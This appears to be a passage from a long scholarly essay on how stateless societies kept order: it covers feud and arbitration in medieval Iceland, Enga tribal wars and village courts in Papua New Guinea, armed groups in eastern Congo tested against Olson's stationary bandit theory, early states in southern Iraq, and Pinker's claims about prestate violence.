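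The anthropologist Max Gluckman gave the classic statement of the theory in "The Peace in the Feud" (1955). He drew on E. E. Evans-Pritchard's fieldwork among the Nuer, cattle herders of southern Sudan who had no rulers. A Nuer man had to marry outside his kin group, and he often lived and herded among people who were not his closest kin. When two groups quarreled, some people belonged to one side by birth and to the other by marriage or residence. They could not fight without harming their own interests, so they pressed for a settlement. A ritual expert, who had no power to command, then negotiated it. Gluckman recognized that groups living far apart had fewer such ties and that their feuds could go on indefinitely.

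Marriage ties don't always prevent fighting. Enga clans went to war with the same nearby clans they took wives from. The ties may do more to end a war than to prevent one, since in-laws on opposite sides can still talk to each other.

### A claim in Iceland

Norse settlers reached Iceland in about 870, and in about 930 they founded a General Assembly that met every summer. Until 1262–64 the island had no king, army or police. According to *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order* (Gogłoza, 2018), the island's only public official was the Lawspeaker, who had no executive power. Local leaders, or chieftains, voted on the laws and appointed the judges. A chieftaincy was private property, which its holder could sell, give away or leave to an heir. Farmers who met a property qualification chose which chieftain to follow and could switch to another, though normally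 only within their own quarter of the country.

The historian Sigurðsson's *The Role of Arbitration in the Settlement of Disputes in Iceland* describes what usually happened when a man wounded a farmer who followed a different chieftain. The farmer went to his own chieftain, who took over the case. Whether the farmer was in the right mattered less than the risk that the chieftain's other followers would notice a refusal and might leave. The chieftain could then sue at an assembly, often just to put pressure on the other side.

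At this point mediators usually appeared and asked for a truce. In smaller disputes they were mostly farmers with friends or relatives on both sides, as Gluckman's theory predicts. In one saga, some of them explain, "We are friends of both and are obliged to intervene." If the mediators succeeded, the two sides shook hands on arbitration, and each usually named the same number of arbitrators. The arbitrators set off the injuries on one side against those on the other and fixed a fine for the difference. They could impose outlawry, or take away land or a chieftaincy, only if the parties had agreed to it beforehand.

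If the parties did not settle, a court could sentence the attacker to three years' exile or to full outlawry. A full outlaw lost his property, and anyone could kill him without owing compensation. But the winner had to carry out the sentence himself and keep the outlaw's friends from sheltering him, so a farmer who won a case against a chieftain as strong as his own might still get nothing. Sigurðsson concludes that the courts were poorly suited to settling cases and that arbitration settled almost all the major ones.

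A strong enough arbitrator could make even an angry man back down. In about 1180, the wife of a chieftain named Páll Sölvason tried to gouge out an eye of another chieftain, Hvamm-Sturla, and wounded him in the face. Páll's side let Sturla set his own compensation, which obliged him to be moderate, but he asked for the value of 240 cows. Páll took the case to Jón Loptsson, the most powerful chieftain in Iceland, who made Sturla lower his demand. Jón then offered to foster Sturla's son Snorri, invited Sturla to a church feast and gave him presents. The final award was worth 30 cows.

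Sturla's earlier quarrel with the chieftain Einar Thorgilsson shows what could happen when nobody settled a case. It began in about 1157, when Einar's sister had a child by one of Sturla's relatives by marriage. The man denied being the father and cleared himself by carrying hot iron, and the bishop fined Einar for the accusation. Einar later learned that the accusation was true and that Sturla had known. He sued, Sturla countersued over the unpaid fine, and the courts sentenced both to three years' exile. Neither seems to have gone. They seized each other's property, and the next year Einar looted and burned Sturla's farm. Further rounds of arbitration failed, and in 1171 the two sides fought a battle, which Einar lost. Their friends then persuaded them to accept a ruling from Jón Loptsson and another leading chieftain, and they made peace in 1172.

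Icelanders also used arbitration to settle their largest political dispute. In 999 or 1000, the Christians and the heathens at the General Assembly declared that they would live under separate laws. Both sides agreed to let the Lawspeaker decide for everyone, although he was a heathen. After a day and a night he chose Christianity, but allowed people to keep eating horse meat and abandoning unwanted infants.

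### Was it a good system?

The economist David Friedman thought so. In *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law* (1979), he pointed out that an Icelandic victim owned his claim and could give or sell it. A man too weak to collect a fine could hand his case to a stronger man, who stood to gain money and reputation by winning it. In the game of attack, this raised p, the chance that an attacker would have to pay, even when the victim was poor. Friedman also wrote that in the last half century of Icelandic independence, a period Icelanders themselves considered intolerable, people killed each other at about the murder rate of the United States in the 1970s.

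Gogłoza accepts much of this as a summary of the law on paper but thinks it leaves out most of the population. Libertarian admirers of Iceland, who took up Friedman's case study after he reprinted a version of it in 1989, describe a society of free farmers choosing whom to buy protection from. In the early 1100s there were 4,560 farmers with full rights among some 60,000 people. Most of the others were dependents and laborers, who had to live in a farmer's household and belonged to whichever chieftain he followed. An able-bodied person with no household could become an outlaw, and people could castrate or kill such vagrants without legal liability. Captives from raids abroad were slaves, probably until the mid-11th century, and throughout Iceland's independence debtors could become bondsmen.

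The figure of 4,560 counts only heads of households, each with about 13 people, so it is a weaker objection to Friedman's case than it seems. Gogłoza's argument about tenants is a stronger one. A farmer who rented his land, and perhaps his cows, from a chieftain could not easily follow another chieftain. The archaeologist Orri Vésteinsson estimates that farmers leased 2,500 farms in the 12th century and thinks these tenants were free only in a technical sense. Sigurðsson puts tenants at no more than a quarter of farmers even in the 13th century and considers them fairly independent. If Vésteinsson is right, the competition between chieftains that Friedman relied on mostly benefited the richer farmers.

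In *Bloodtaking and Peacemaking* (1990), the legal historian William Ian Miller described Icelandic feuding as a kind of exchange, in which two groups take turns injuring each other and keep track of who owes whom. Going to court was one possible move in a feud, and people settled partly because they feared what the other side would do next. On this account, the threat of violence kept much of the peace, and people had to carry it out occasionally to keep it credible.

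Sigurðsson thinks that Miller and another historian, Jesse Byock, underestimated arbitration. He argues that most disputes ended within weeks or months, so Iceland did not have factions that fought for decades over an old injury. He regards the 14-year quarrel between Einar and Sturla as a rare exception, whereas Gogłoza writes of insults that set off chains of blood feuds. Sigurðsson also disagrees with Miller and Byock about the mediators. They describe mediators as men of good will who risked becoming targets of revenge, but he thinks many stepped in because they had obligations to both sides and could not support either.

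The evidence can't fully settle how often the transfer of claims protected the weak. All of these scholars rely heavily on the sagas, and most of the sagas about the years 930 to 1030 date from some two centuries later. The sagas are also mainly about prominent men and quarrels that made good stories, so an injured farmhand whose claim no chieftain wanted to take up would leave no trace in them.

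### From many chieftains to one king

Iceland once had 39 chieftaincies by the usual count, but by about 1220 some seven men controlled them. The rules let a man buy or inherit several chieftaincies, and competition encouraged this concentration. According to Sigurðsson, a chieftain who won disputes attracted more followers, which made him stronger in the next one. Chieftains who lost sold their chieftaincies. From about 1097, part of a new tithe also went to church owners, who were often chieftains.

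Private enforcement had been tolerable because farmers could threaten to leave and arbitrators were at least as powerful as the parties. The concentration of power removed both safeguards. When one family held a whole region, a farmer there could no longer threaten to leave, much as a forager can't escape a greedy leader with no other land to go to. Jón Loptsson had been powerful enough to overrule Sturla, but by the 1220s the strongest men in Iceland were fighting each other, and nobody else was powerful enough to arbitrate.

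From about 1220, King Hákon of Norway recruited Icelandic chieftains as his retainers. They wanted his support against their rivals, and in return they gradually handed over their chieftaincies to him. Retainers had to let the king or his representatives settle disputes among them, and in 1242 a retainer for the first time asked the king for a verdict on an Icelandic chieftain who was not a retainer. The Icelanders accepted the king's rule in 1262–64, and a new law code abolished the office of chieftain in 1271.

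Sigurðsson writes that submission brought peace, and that later conflicts among leading Icelanders were nothing like the battles of 1220 to 1260. This fits Hobbes's idea that a power above all the rivals can pacify them. Hákon deserves only part of the credit, however, because he had earlier worsened the conflict by backing the warring chieftains and making them stronger. Ordinary farmers gained peace but lost their hold over their leaders. Chieftains had needed farmers' support and so had to protect them, while royal officials got their power from the king and prosecuted men who had once been their friends.

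### The Enga: pigs, colonial rule and guns

The Enga live in the highlands of Papua New Guinea, in about 110 tribes divided into clans of a few hundred people. *How Tribal Courts Can End War*, a University of Utah account from 2012, traces their history to the arrival of the sweet potato about 350 years ago. The new crop let people feed many more pigs, and families moved to the most fertile land and fought over it. In about 1850, clans began to give their enemies pigs and other valuables as compensation for the people they had killed. Around the same time, an exchange network called the Tee was growing, and it eventually involved 60,000 people and hundreds of thousands of pigs. A clan that stayed at war endangered its trade. Live Science's *Old Traditions Ease Tribes' Modern Warfare* quotes the anthropologist Polly Wiessner, who has studied the Enga since 1985, as saying that war was partly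 a way to keep clans in balance so that exchange could continue.

Australia took control in the 1950s. Armed officers kept the peace, and people took their disputes to court. This worked, but fighting resumed a few years before Papua New Guinea became independent in 1975. The Enga held the last great Tee exchange in 1978–79. By then clans no longer had the colonial police or the full network of trade that had once given them a reason to settle disputes.

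In 1974 the government set up village courts, in which elected local magistrates apply custom. Operation Mekim Save, a branch created in 1982, deals with wars between clans. For some years the wars stayed small, and Wiessner remembers taking lunch up a hill to watch one. People could have obtained guns, but they refused to use them in war because they didn't want to wipe each other out.

In 1990 some young men broke this rule, against the wishes of most people, and set off an arms race. As in Hobbes's account of diffidence, a clan that suspected its neighbors of having rifles was in danger until it had some too. Fighters got weapons from businessmen and politicians, or through the police and army, and clans hired skilled gunmen known as Rambos. Ambushes and raids replaced open battles. When one elder tried to stop a conflict in the old way, young men with high-powered weapons told him to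 leave and said his day had "come and gone."

### What the village courts achieved

Wiessner and Nitze Pupu, an Enga law graduate, studied what happened over the next two decades. *Toward peace* (Wiessner and Pupu, 2012) combines evidence on precolonial warfare with data on 501 recent wars and 129 customary court sessions. They defined a war as an organized armed conflict between political communities that ended in a peace agreement. The wars of 1991 to 2010 killed 4,816 people, about 1% of the population, or roughly 50 to 60 deaths per 100,000 people a year.

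| Period | Average deaths per war |
|---|---|
| Before colonial rule | 3.7 |
| 1991–95 | 19 |
| 1996–2000 | 17 |
| 2001–05 | 10 |
| 2006–10 | 5 |

Enga wars became less deadly between the early 1990s and 2006–10. The share with more than 50 deaths fell from 9% to 1%, while the share with one to five deaths rose from 23% to 74%.

The fall in average deaths per war from 19 to 5 exaggerates the improvement somewhat, because the number of wars kept rising until about 2009. Quicker peace agreements could also split one long war into several short ones, each with fewer deaths, if a war is counted as over once peace is agreed. But the number of wars would have had to almost quadruple to cancel out the fall, and Wiessner and Pupu found that total deaths declined too. Their evidence that war became rare is weaker, since it comes mostly from 2010 and 2011.

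The courts alone can't explain the change. Operation Mekim Save had existed since 1982 and did not prevent the mass killing of the 1990s. Wiessner gives three reasons for the turn to peace: people were economically exhausted, the village courts offered a familiar way to settle disputes, and the churches gave them an ideology of peace. Exhaustion probably came first. The young fighters depended on their clans for money and encouragement, and in about 2005 the public stopped providing either. The magistrates had also acquired cellphones and better vehicles, so they could reach a fight before it grew.

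What the courts offered was compensation. In state district courts, only 10% of cases ended in a fine or jail, because witnesses failed to appear or the parties took the case elsewhere. In the intertribal courts, 98% ended in an order to pay compensation, a mediated settlement or an agreement to negotiate. (An agreement to negotiate is a long way from a payment, so the two figures are not quite comparable.)

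Arizona State University's later *Community input is crucial to restoring justice in some small societies* describes how the payments come about. Wiessner and a team of Enga collaborators watched both the crowd and the magistrates in 333 village court cases, then checked what people had paid. In one case a man beat someone who had stolen from him, and the thief then badly injured the man's hand. The magistrates ordered compensation in livestock and cash, and the thief's family and clan gave far more than required, as was common. The crowd stayed quiet in only 44% of cases, and no court recommended jail. Collective liability works here much as it should in theory, because relatives who have paid once have a reason to keep the offender out of trouble.

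*Norm violations and punishments across human societies* compares these cases with 444 offenses among the Mentawai, farmers in Indonesia. Mentawai victims usually demanded the punishment and third parties mostly mediated, so in both places third parties did more to mend relationships than to punish.

Compensation can also let a killer go free. IIRP, a restorative justice organization, recounts the case of a man who raped and killed a mother of five. Her husband took the man to village court instead of sending him to jail, because compensation would help the husband remarry and pay his children's school fees. The settlement probably prevented a war between two clans.

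### War again, 2018 to 2026

Wiessner and Pupu warned in 2012 that the peace might not last, citing discontented young men, conflict over mines, and clans growing so large that people would no longer pay for relatives they barely knew. *The Challenges of Village Courts and Operation Mekim Save among the Enga* (Pupu and Wiessner, 2018), based on some 1,000 court cases, also reports a problem with young, untrained magistrates who did not know custom well.

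Papua New Guinea has no reliable official count of killings. For *Putting Data Around Intergroup Violence and Sorcery Accusation–Related Violence*, Forsyth, Kipongi and colleagues (2024) searched the two national daily newspapers for 2018 to 2022. They found 281 violent incidents, nearly all in the highlands, with 1,896 reported deaths. Enga had 79 of the incidents, more than any other province. If it had the same share of the deaths, that would be about 107 a year, compared with an average of 241 in 1991–2010. The comparison is rough, because newspapers miss many deaths and the researchers had to convert words into numbers, such as "many" into 10. They also found about half as many reports of peacemaking as of violence, which surprised them.

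Fighting in Enga intensified after the 2022 national elections. Kaiku, Kola and Injo (2025), in *Intergroup War Prevention Strategy*, attribute over 70 deaths to an old feud in the Wapenamanda district that the elections had reignited. On February 18, 2024, at least 49 people died, the worst toll in the recent cycle of violence according to Alois (2024), in *Q&A*. A tribe, its allies and hired gunmen were ambushed on their way to attack a neighboring tribe, New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported. In September, fighting among 17 tribes killed up to 30 more people near the Porgera gold mine, according to Kabuni (2024), in *Enga tribal fights highlight PNG's top security threat comes from within*. The police blamed illegal miners and settlers, while a local member of parliament blamed the hasty reopening of the mine, Devpolicy Blog (2024) reported.

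The Wapenamanda groups signed peace accords in July 2024, but fighting broke out again in August 2025. Devpolicy Blog's *Slow peacebuilding to prevent the outbreak of fighting following peace* (2025) questions whether enough was done to maintain the peace after the signing. The police and army deal with small breaches case by case, which is expensive, and they may lack local knowledge. Local church leaders and magistrates could respond faster, but they have no steady funding for transport and phones. In November 2024, the government passed a Counter-Terrorism Act that treats tribal fighting as a form of terrorism. Kaiku and colleagues think the Act is an excuse for heavy-handed policing that does not address the supply of guns, partly because politicians and businessmen are among the suppliers.

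The violence continued into 2026. After killings in Laiagam in June, the police urged two communities to stay calm and let the law take its course (Jimal, 2026, *Enga PPC Says the Law Will Take Its Course Following Killings*). *Does extreme rainfall trigger tribal violence in PNG?* (O'Regan, 2026) found that violence in Enga clusters around Porgera, where people have long disputed land and royalties. In August the provincial governor, Peter Ipatas, backed a national gun amnesty, asked for more police, and told people to cooperate with the village court magistrates (Dumavi, 2026, *Ipatas Backs Gun Amnesty in Enga Province*).

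The finding that wars became shorter and less deadly between 2005 and 2010 still holds, but it does not show that customary courts can control modern weapons permanently. The courts succeeded when the public had turned against the fighters, and the guns stayed in the villages. Elections and mining money later gave outsiders reasons to pay for new wars, and a magistrate who can offer only compensation has little power over a politician in a distant city.

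### What broke private enforcement

In Iceland, a chieftain still needed many followers to win, so power went to whoever could gather the most, until a handful of men had nearly all of it. Among the Enga, cheap guns had almost the opposite effect. A few young men with rifles could defy the elders, and no clan leader could be sure of controlling the fighters on his own side. Guns also increased the compensation needed to settle a war. A war in the early 1990s left about five times as many deaths to compensate as a precolonial one, while the number of relatives who could contribute pigs had not grown nearly as fast as the compensation owed for each war.

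In both breakdowns, the people who decided to fight no longer depended on the people who suffered from the fighting. Icelandic chieftains with a king's support and no rivals nearby could ignore their farmers. Enga gunmen could be stopped while their clans were paying for the war, but it is harder to cut off support for those with a patron in business or politics. Cross-cutting ties and compensation restrain people who have something to lose from a neighbor's anger, and both societies produced fighters who had little to lose.

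A power above the fighters can replace that dependence, as the Norwegian king did in Iceland, but it has its own interests. The king's officials were entitled to a share of the fines in the cases they handled. When Bishop Árni kept arbitrating between ordinary Icelanders after 1269, the officials objected because every dispute he settled cost them money.

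## Armed groups in eastern Congo and the theory of the state as a protection racket

Several scholars think the first rulers had a financial interest in keeping the peace, as the king's officials did in Iceland. On this account, armed men seized control of people who produced something worth taking, then fought off other robbers so they could keep taking it. Since the 1990s, armed groups in eastern Congo have governed, taxed and robbed villages that the national government could not reach, and economists have used the groups' behavior to test parts of the argument.

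### Conquest, and nowhere to go

The German sociologist Franz Oppenheimer argued in *The State* (1908) that people can get what they want through work and trade, which he called the economic means, or by taking what others have produced, which he called the political means. He thought states arose when herders conquered farmers. At first the herders killed and burned, like a bear that wrecks a beehive to get the honey. In time they learned to act like beekeepers, who leave the bees enough honey to survive the winter. They then had reason to drive off other raiders and settle the farmers' quarrels, because raids and quarrels reduced the tribute they could collect. Conquest by herders can't explain every state, since the first states in Mexico arose where people had no herds, but later versions of the theory keep the contrast between the bear and the beekeeper.

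In *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970), the American anthropologist Robert Carneiro pointed out that war is nearly universal but early states were rare. He thought states formed where the losers of a war could not leave. In the Amazon basin, a defeated village could move and clear another patch of forest. In the narrow valleys of coastal Peru, desert, mountains and sea blocked the way, so once the good land was full, the losers had to stay and pay tribute. Carneiro called this circumscription. A conqueror, like a greedy leader of foragers, can take more from people who have nowhere better to go.

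*War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, by the sociologist Charles Tilly (1985), covers a later period, the last few centuries in Europe. Tilly called war making and state making "quintessential protection rackets with the advantage of legitimacy." A racketeer sells people protection from a danger that he creates or exaggerates. European rulers fought rivals abroad, crushed rivals at home, protected the subjects who paid them, and collected the money for all of this. They wanted to win wars, and the tax offices and courts they set up along the way became national states, which they had not set out to build. Stronger neighbors absorbed the great majority of the political units that had existed in 1500.

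### Why a bandit might settle down

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) started from the case of a warlord in 1920s China. The warlord taxed people heavily, yet they seem to have preferred him to the roving bandits he drove off. Olson called such a ruler a stationary bandit, who stays in one place and taxes it regularly instead of plundering it once.

People work less when they keep less, so suppose a village's yearly output is 100(1 − t), where t is the share the ruler takes. The ruler collects 100t(1 − t), which is 16 at a rate of 20%, 25 at 50% and 16 again at 80%, so a ruler who only wants revenue takes half. Output is then 50, and the villagers keep 25. A raider who takes everything leaves no seed or cattle and gives nobody a reason to plant, so there is nothing to take the next year.

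The settled ruler also has a reason to protect the village. If he spends 4 on guards who keep thieves away, and output rises by a fifth to 120(1 − t), his revenue rises from 25 to 30. He gains 1 after paying the guards, and the villagers keep 30 instead of 25. But if the guards cost 6, he won't hire them, even though the village would produce 10 more. So he provides some protection, but less than would be best for him and the villagers combined. Hobbes made a similar point when he wrote that a monarch's riches and power come only from those of his subjects.

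This restraint depends on how long the ruler expects to keep control. Let s be his chance of keeping the village from each year to the next. If he taxes at 50%, he can expect a total of 25/(1 − s), whereas seizing the whole harvest gets him 50 once. Taxing is better when s is above one half. It is worth 250 at s = 0.9 but only about 31 at s = 0.2, so a ruler who expects to lose the village soon gains more by seizing everything.

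### Reconstructing the history of 239 villages

This is hard to test because states produce most statistics, so places without a state rarely have any. For *On the Origins of the State* (2018), the economist Sánchez de la Sierra collected his own data in the Congolese provinces of North and South Kivu. Some of the armed groups there resemble small governments. In 2017 one of them, the NDC-R, had 2,377 fighters and administrators and controlled 108 villages. It held a census in each village, collected a monthly tax from every adult, and ran courts and an intelligence agency. It also charged businesses a 10% tax on sales, a rate it set to compete with the Congolese state's.

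Ten surveyors visited 239 villages and asked about 411 mines connected to them. They stayed a week in each village and trained village elders and people from the mining trade as "history specialists" to reconstruct its past. Meanwhile, the surveyors interviewed six to eight randomly chosen households in private. At the end of the week, the surveyors and specialists spent a day comparing their accounts and correcting errors. This produced a yearly record, starting in 1995, of who had attacked, controlled, taxed and protected each place.

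Memory is a weak point of this method. Villagers' recollections of mineral prices were so unreliable that Sánchez de la Sierra used American prices instead. People probably remember a massacre or a new roadblock better than a price, but they could still get the year wrong.

### Coltan at the mine, gold in the village

Two changes in world markets made the villages' minerals more valuable. In 2000 Sony was releasing the PlayStation 2 for the Christmas season, and the console used coltan, a metal ore mined in eastern Congo. Processing firms rushed to buy the ore, and its price rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. Over the following decade, investors looking for a safe place to put their money drove the price of gold to as much as six times its earlier level by 2012.

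Gold is easier to hide than coltan. Porters carry coltan on foot in bags of up to 75 kilograms, so armed men at a roadblock can see how much there is and demand a share. A gold miner typically finds between a tenth of a gram and ten grams a day, which he can hide in his clothes or swallow. The armed groups could still tax gold miners indirectly, by selling permits to work at the mine or by taxing the villages, on average ten hours' walk away, where miners' families lived and spent the money.

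The table gives the percentage-point change in the yearly chance of each outcome when the mineral's price doubles, calculated from Sánchez de la Sierra's estimates.

| Outcome | Coltan price doubles | Gold price doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Armed group controls the mine | +5 | no clear change |
| Armed group taxes output leaving the mine | +4 | no clear change |
| Armed group controls the village | no clear change | +8 |
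| Armed group provides security in the village | no clear change | +10 |
| Armed group runs a tax office in the village | −3 | +5 |

These effects are moderate. The price rise from $90 to $590 would make an armed group about 13 percentage points more likely to control a coltan mine. The effect occurred mostly at mines near airstrips, where traders could fly the coltan out, and it took three to six years to fade.

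The armed groups fought for the mines before they protected anyone. In 2000, the share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 points in gold areas. The roadblocks and guards were a result of this violence, so an account of pacification that started with them would be incomplete.

High coltan prices also led groups to close tax offices and courts in nearby villages, presumably because roadblocks raised money with less effort. *On the origins of the state* (Sanchez de la Sierra, 2017) compares this with European history. England's rulers could rely on customs duties at ports, while France's had to tax small transactions across the interior and built a larger administration to do it.

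The gold result is less certain than the coltan result. *On the Origins of States* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2015), an earlier version of the study, covered fewer places and found no effect of gold. The armed groups also changed between the two booms. Congolese army units, which ran their own protection rackets, were absent from the area in 2000 but common when gold was expensive, and they account for much of the response to gold. Some of the difference between the results for the two minerals could therefore come from differences between the armed groups.

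### Which bandits helped

Sánchez de la Sierra recorded 615 episodes in which an armed group settled in a village. Outside organizations, often from a foreign ethnic group, accounted for 37% of these episodes, army units for 26%, regional militias for 19% and the villagers' own militias for 18%. To measure how well households were doing, he combined cattle purchases, weddings and the arrival of migrants, which people remember fairly well.

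Villages did better in years when a militia controlled them than in years with no settled group, by 0.24 standard deviations (a measure of how much the villages typically varied). They did better by 0.32 under army units and slightly worse under outside groups, though the latter difference was indistinguishable from zero. Armed groups may have chosen villages that were about to prosper, so Sánchez de la Sierra also studied a 2003 peace agreement that made many groups leave for reasons unrelated to the villages. By this method, the benefit of a militia was 0.71 standard deviations, and the effect of the main outside group was again indistinguishable from zero.

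He concludes that bandits help people for whom they have some concern. The evidence doesn't fit this neatly, because the benefit came from regional militias, which households regarded as legitimate in only 20% of episodes. Households regarded the villagers' own militias as legitimate in 75% of episodes, but those militias had no measurable effect, perhaps because they were too weak to protect anyone.

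The result for outside groups is consistent with Olson's argument. In that argument, subjects are better off with a settled bandit than with roving ones, but a ruler who takes as much as he profitably can may leave them no better off than with no bandit.

### After the taxing stopped

*Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2024) tested the part of Olson's argument about time. It studied the FDLR, a group founded by Rwandan soldiers and militiamen who had fled to Congo after the 1994 genocide. The FDLR began settling in Basile, a remote district of South Kivu, in 2005, and by 2009 it controlled most of the villages there. It charged each household about $65 a year, ran courts and kept other groups out. Attacks by any armed group were half as frequent there as in the other surveyed villages. The chiefs in one area had asked the FDLR to come, and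 it stationed five or six fighters in each village.

In March 2009 the Congolese army and the United Nations began Operation Kimia II, with 30,000 soldiers against at most 4,000 FDLR fighters. The government had agreed to it as a concession to Rwanda over a conflict in another province, so the timing had little to do with events in Basile. The FDLR withdrew into a nearby forest without much of a fight and by 2011 had lost 90% of its villages. The army took over taxation, but its soldiers often lived in distant barracks, and the FDLR came back at night to rob the people it had once taxed, some of whom knew their attackers by name.

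The next table compares villages the FDLR had controlled with other villages, before and after the operation. The first four rows give the chance that a village suffered each kind of violence in a given year, and the last two give yearly amounts per household.

| | Before Kimia II | Change caused by Kimia II |
|---|---|---|
| Attack by the FDLR | 7% | +24 points |
| Plunder | 7% | +20 points |
| Kidnapping | 6% | +23 points |
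| Rape | 4% | +12 points |
| Taxes paid to all armed groups | $67 | −$27 |
| Goods stolen | $0.50 | +$3.50 |

Households lost less money after the operation, but they were in much more danger for four or five years. Henn and colleagues found no clear change in deaths. The attacks ended when the army secured the area and the FDLR moved to other provinces.

They explain this with the same calculation as in the harvest example. An average raid brought in goods worth $5,465, while taxing a village brought in about $1,490 a month. A group that expected to stay for more than 3.7 months would earn more by taxing, but Kimia II made staying impossible. *On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, quotes a former fighter: "the bandit is only your friend if he gets something out of it."

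Henn and colleagues checked several other motives that could have produced the same attacks. If the FDLR had been punishing villagers for siding with the army, it should have targeted households connected to officials or chiefs, but it targeted rich ones. If it had been trying to win the villages back, it would have attacked the army, but it avoided villages with soldiers in them. The FDLR had also become poorer, which might have made it rob anyone it could reach. But attacks increased only in villages where it could no longer collect regularly, so poverty alone doesn't explain the pattern.

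The government had tried a different method in the 2003 agreement, when it gave rebels positions in the army in return for their territory. Within three years the rebels controlled less than 10% of the affected villages, down from 90%, and violence there fell instead of rising. But many new armed groups formed in the following years, and some demanded government posts. Henn and colleagues suspect that people learned from the agreement that rebellion is rewarded, though the evidence is mainly the timing.

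### States built to dig canals

According to another group of theories, people set up governments because they needed something families could not provide on their own. *The Economic Origins of Government* (Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring, 2022) compares this view with the extractive one in southern Iraq, where some of the first states arose. By about 3000 BCE the region had become so dry that people could farm only with river water. In about 2850 BCE, after extreme rain upstream, a river broke through its banks and took a new course within weeks, leaving some farmland without water.

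The people there could leave, become nomads or dig a canal. Canals were often so long that several communities had to cooperate to dig one. Allen and colleagues reasoned that if states began as rackets, they should have formed where the river still ran, because dry land yields nothing to tax. States should have formed where the river had moved away if people built them to cooperate.

Allen and colleagues divided the region into squares five kilometers wide and recorded what archaeologists had found in each for five periods between 3900 and 2700 BCE. Where the river had moved away, the chance that a square belonged to a state rose by 13 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 6%. The increase came from new states rather than the expansion of old ones. Canals became about 40% more likely, and records of tribute in the nearest city became twice as likely. The effect was strongest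 where many people already lived and irrigation could produce large harvests, which may help explain why states were rare elsewhere.

They also describe a government that would have been poorly equipped to run a protection racket. People lived in lineages, large kin groups that settled their own disputes. The king, or lugal, worked through the lineage heads and had no enforceable authority over individuals. In an analysis of 5,885 clay tablets, lineage heads appear more often in government records after states formed.

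This is good evidence that early states in Iraq formed where people needed canals, but weaker evidence that they formed by consent. A canal turns dry land into taxable land, and anyone who controls its gates can cut off a farmer who refuses to pay. A strongman who organized the digging could have expected tribute for generations, so Olson's bandit would have had reason to invest in it. Carneiro's argument also applies, because farmers surrounded by desert could not easily leave. The tablets show that people paid tribute, but not whether they paid willingly. The archaeological periods average 235 years, so a state could have begun by agreement and turned into a racket within a single period.

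Allen and colleagues accept that rulers could later turn their power against their subjects. They found that over the next several thousand years, public works remained more likely where rivers had moved away. *The Origins of Political Institutions* describes a similar bargain in Mesopotamia between 3100 and 2550 BCE. In its account, a drier climate made farming less rewarding and rulers more dependent on their subjects, so palaces got more people to farm by offering them land in return for military service.

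### Grain and other visible wealth

Crops, like coltan and gold, differ in how easily they can be taxed. In *Against the Grain* (2017), the political scientist James Scott noted that the early states depended on cereals such as wheat, barley, rice and maize. Grain grows above ground and ripens all at once, so a tax collector knows when to come and can see how much there is. It also keeps for years and is easy to measure and carry. Cassava is harder to tax because it can stay in the ground for many months until the family wants it, and it rots soon after harvest. A collector would have to dig it up himself and use it quickly.

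The economists Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali tested a version of this idea in *The Origin of the State* (2022). They found that hierarchy developed where cereals did much better than roots and tubers. Fertile land by itself had no such effect, contrary to the traditional explanation that it produced a surplus which could support rulers. They argue that farmers who could hide their food had less to fear from robbers and less for a ruler to take. The Enga, who lived on sweet potatoes and had no state until Australia imposed one, fit this pattern, although they also kept pigs, which were easy to see.

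But wealth that is hard to tax doesn't always keep rulers away. Freeze-drying let the Inca state store potatoes. In Congo, armed groups that could not find miners' gold taxed the market where they spent it, which worked because miners have to buy their food. A farmer who eats his own cassava gives a ruler much less to tax, so hidden wealth probably protected people best where they traded little.

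### What militias can show about the first states

The Congolese groups are a poor model for the first kings. They sell to world markets and buy imported guns, and the NDC-R copied its tax tokens from the Belgian colonial government. They live beside a state that can attack or hire them. Bachus (2021), in *When State Institutions Undermine Statebuilding*, argues that military and political elites in eastern Congo use the conflict for profit, and that decades of turmoil have kept them from forming stable, long-term relationships. Many of the bandits in Sánchez de la Sierra's survey were soldiers in the official army. The first rulers had no existing state to join or fear, and no earlier example to copy. None of the groups in the survey has become a state, so studying them can show how a racket starts but not how one lasts for centuries.

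The studies are more useful as a test of motives. Oppenheimer and Olson assumed that armed men would give up robbery for taxation if taxation brought in more, and many scholars found this plausible but couldn't check it. In Congo, armed groups settled where they could tax more, and at least one went back to robbery when it could no longer stay. Its fighters robbed villagers they had lived beside for years, which suggests that familiarity had not replaced self-interest. This evidence makes it more likely that early rulers could have begun as bandits, but it can't show that they did.

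The Iraqi evidence comes from the right period but doesn't show motives. The two accounts are easier to combine than their supporters sometimes suggest, because farmers who need a canal and a strongman who wants tribute can both gain from the same government. They would fight over how much he takes, which depends on whether the farmers can leave, how well they can hide their harvest and how long he expects to rule.

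Protection also has to be judged against the danger people would otherwise face. The FDLR's villages were safer than others in the region, but the region was at war partly because of groups like the FDLR. People may have been in more or less danger before they came under the first kings, and the best direct evidence is the injuries on their skeletons.

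## Skeletons from the ancient Middle East and the Andes, before and after states

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that the rate of violent death fell to about a fifth of its earlier level when the first states formed. He credited the fall to Hobbes's Leviathan. Injuries on ancient skeletons can help check whether violence fell, and archaeologists have compiled records of thousands of skeletons from the Middle East and the Andes, two regions where states arose early. In the Middle East, injuries were most common while the first states were forming and became rarer only later.

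### What Pinker compared

Pinker grouped all societies without a state together, whether they foraged, herded or farmed, and compared them with societies that had a state. Most of his data came from the archaeologist Lawrence Keeley. In *A 2022 Update on Rates of Prestate Violence*, Pinker (2022) describes those data as limited and noisy, and turns to newer estimates by John Halstead and Phil Thomson.

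| Group | Violent deaths per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|
| Recent hunter-gatherers | 124 |
| People before agriculture, from skeletons | 103 |
| Recent subsistence farmers | 595 |
| Early farmers, from skeletons | 277 |
| The 20th century | 75 |
| The 21st century | 8 |

The early farmers' rate is almost four times that of the 20th century, and the recent farmers' rate is almost eight times, so "fivefold" fairly describes the gap between stateless farmers and modern people. For foragers the gap is less than twofold. But the table has no row for ancient states. Modern countries differ from early societies in many other ways, such as having surgeons who can treat wounds that were once fatal, so we can't infer from their low rates what happened when the first kings took power.

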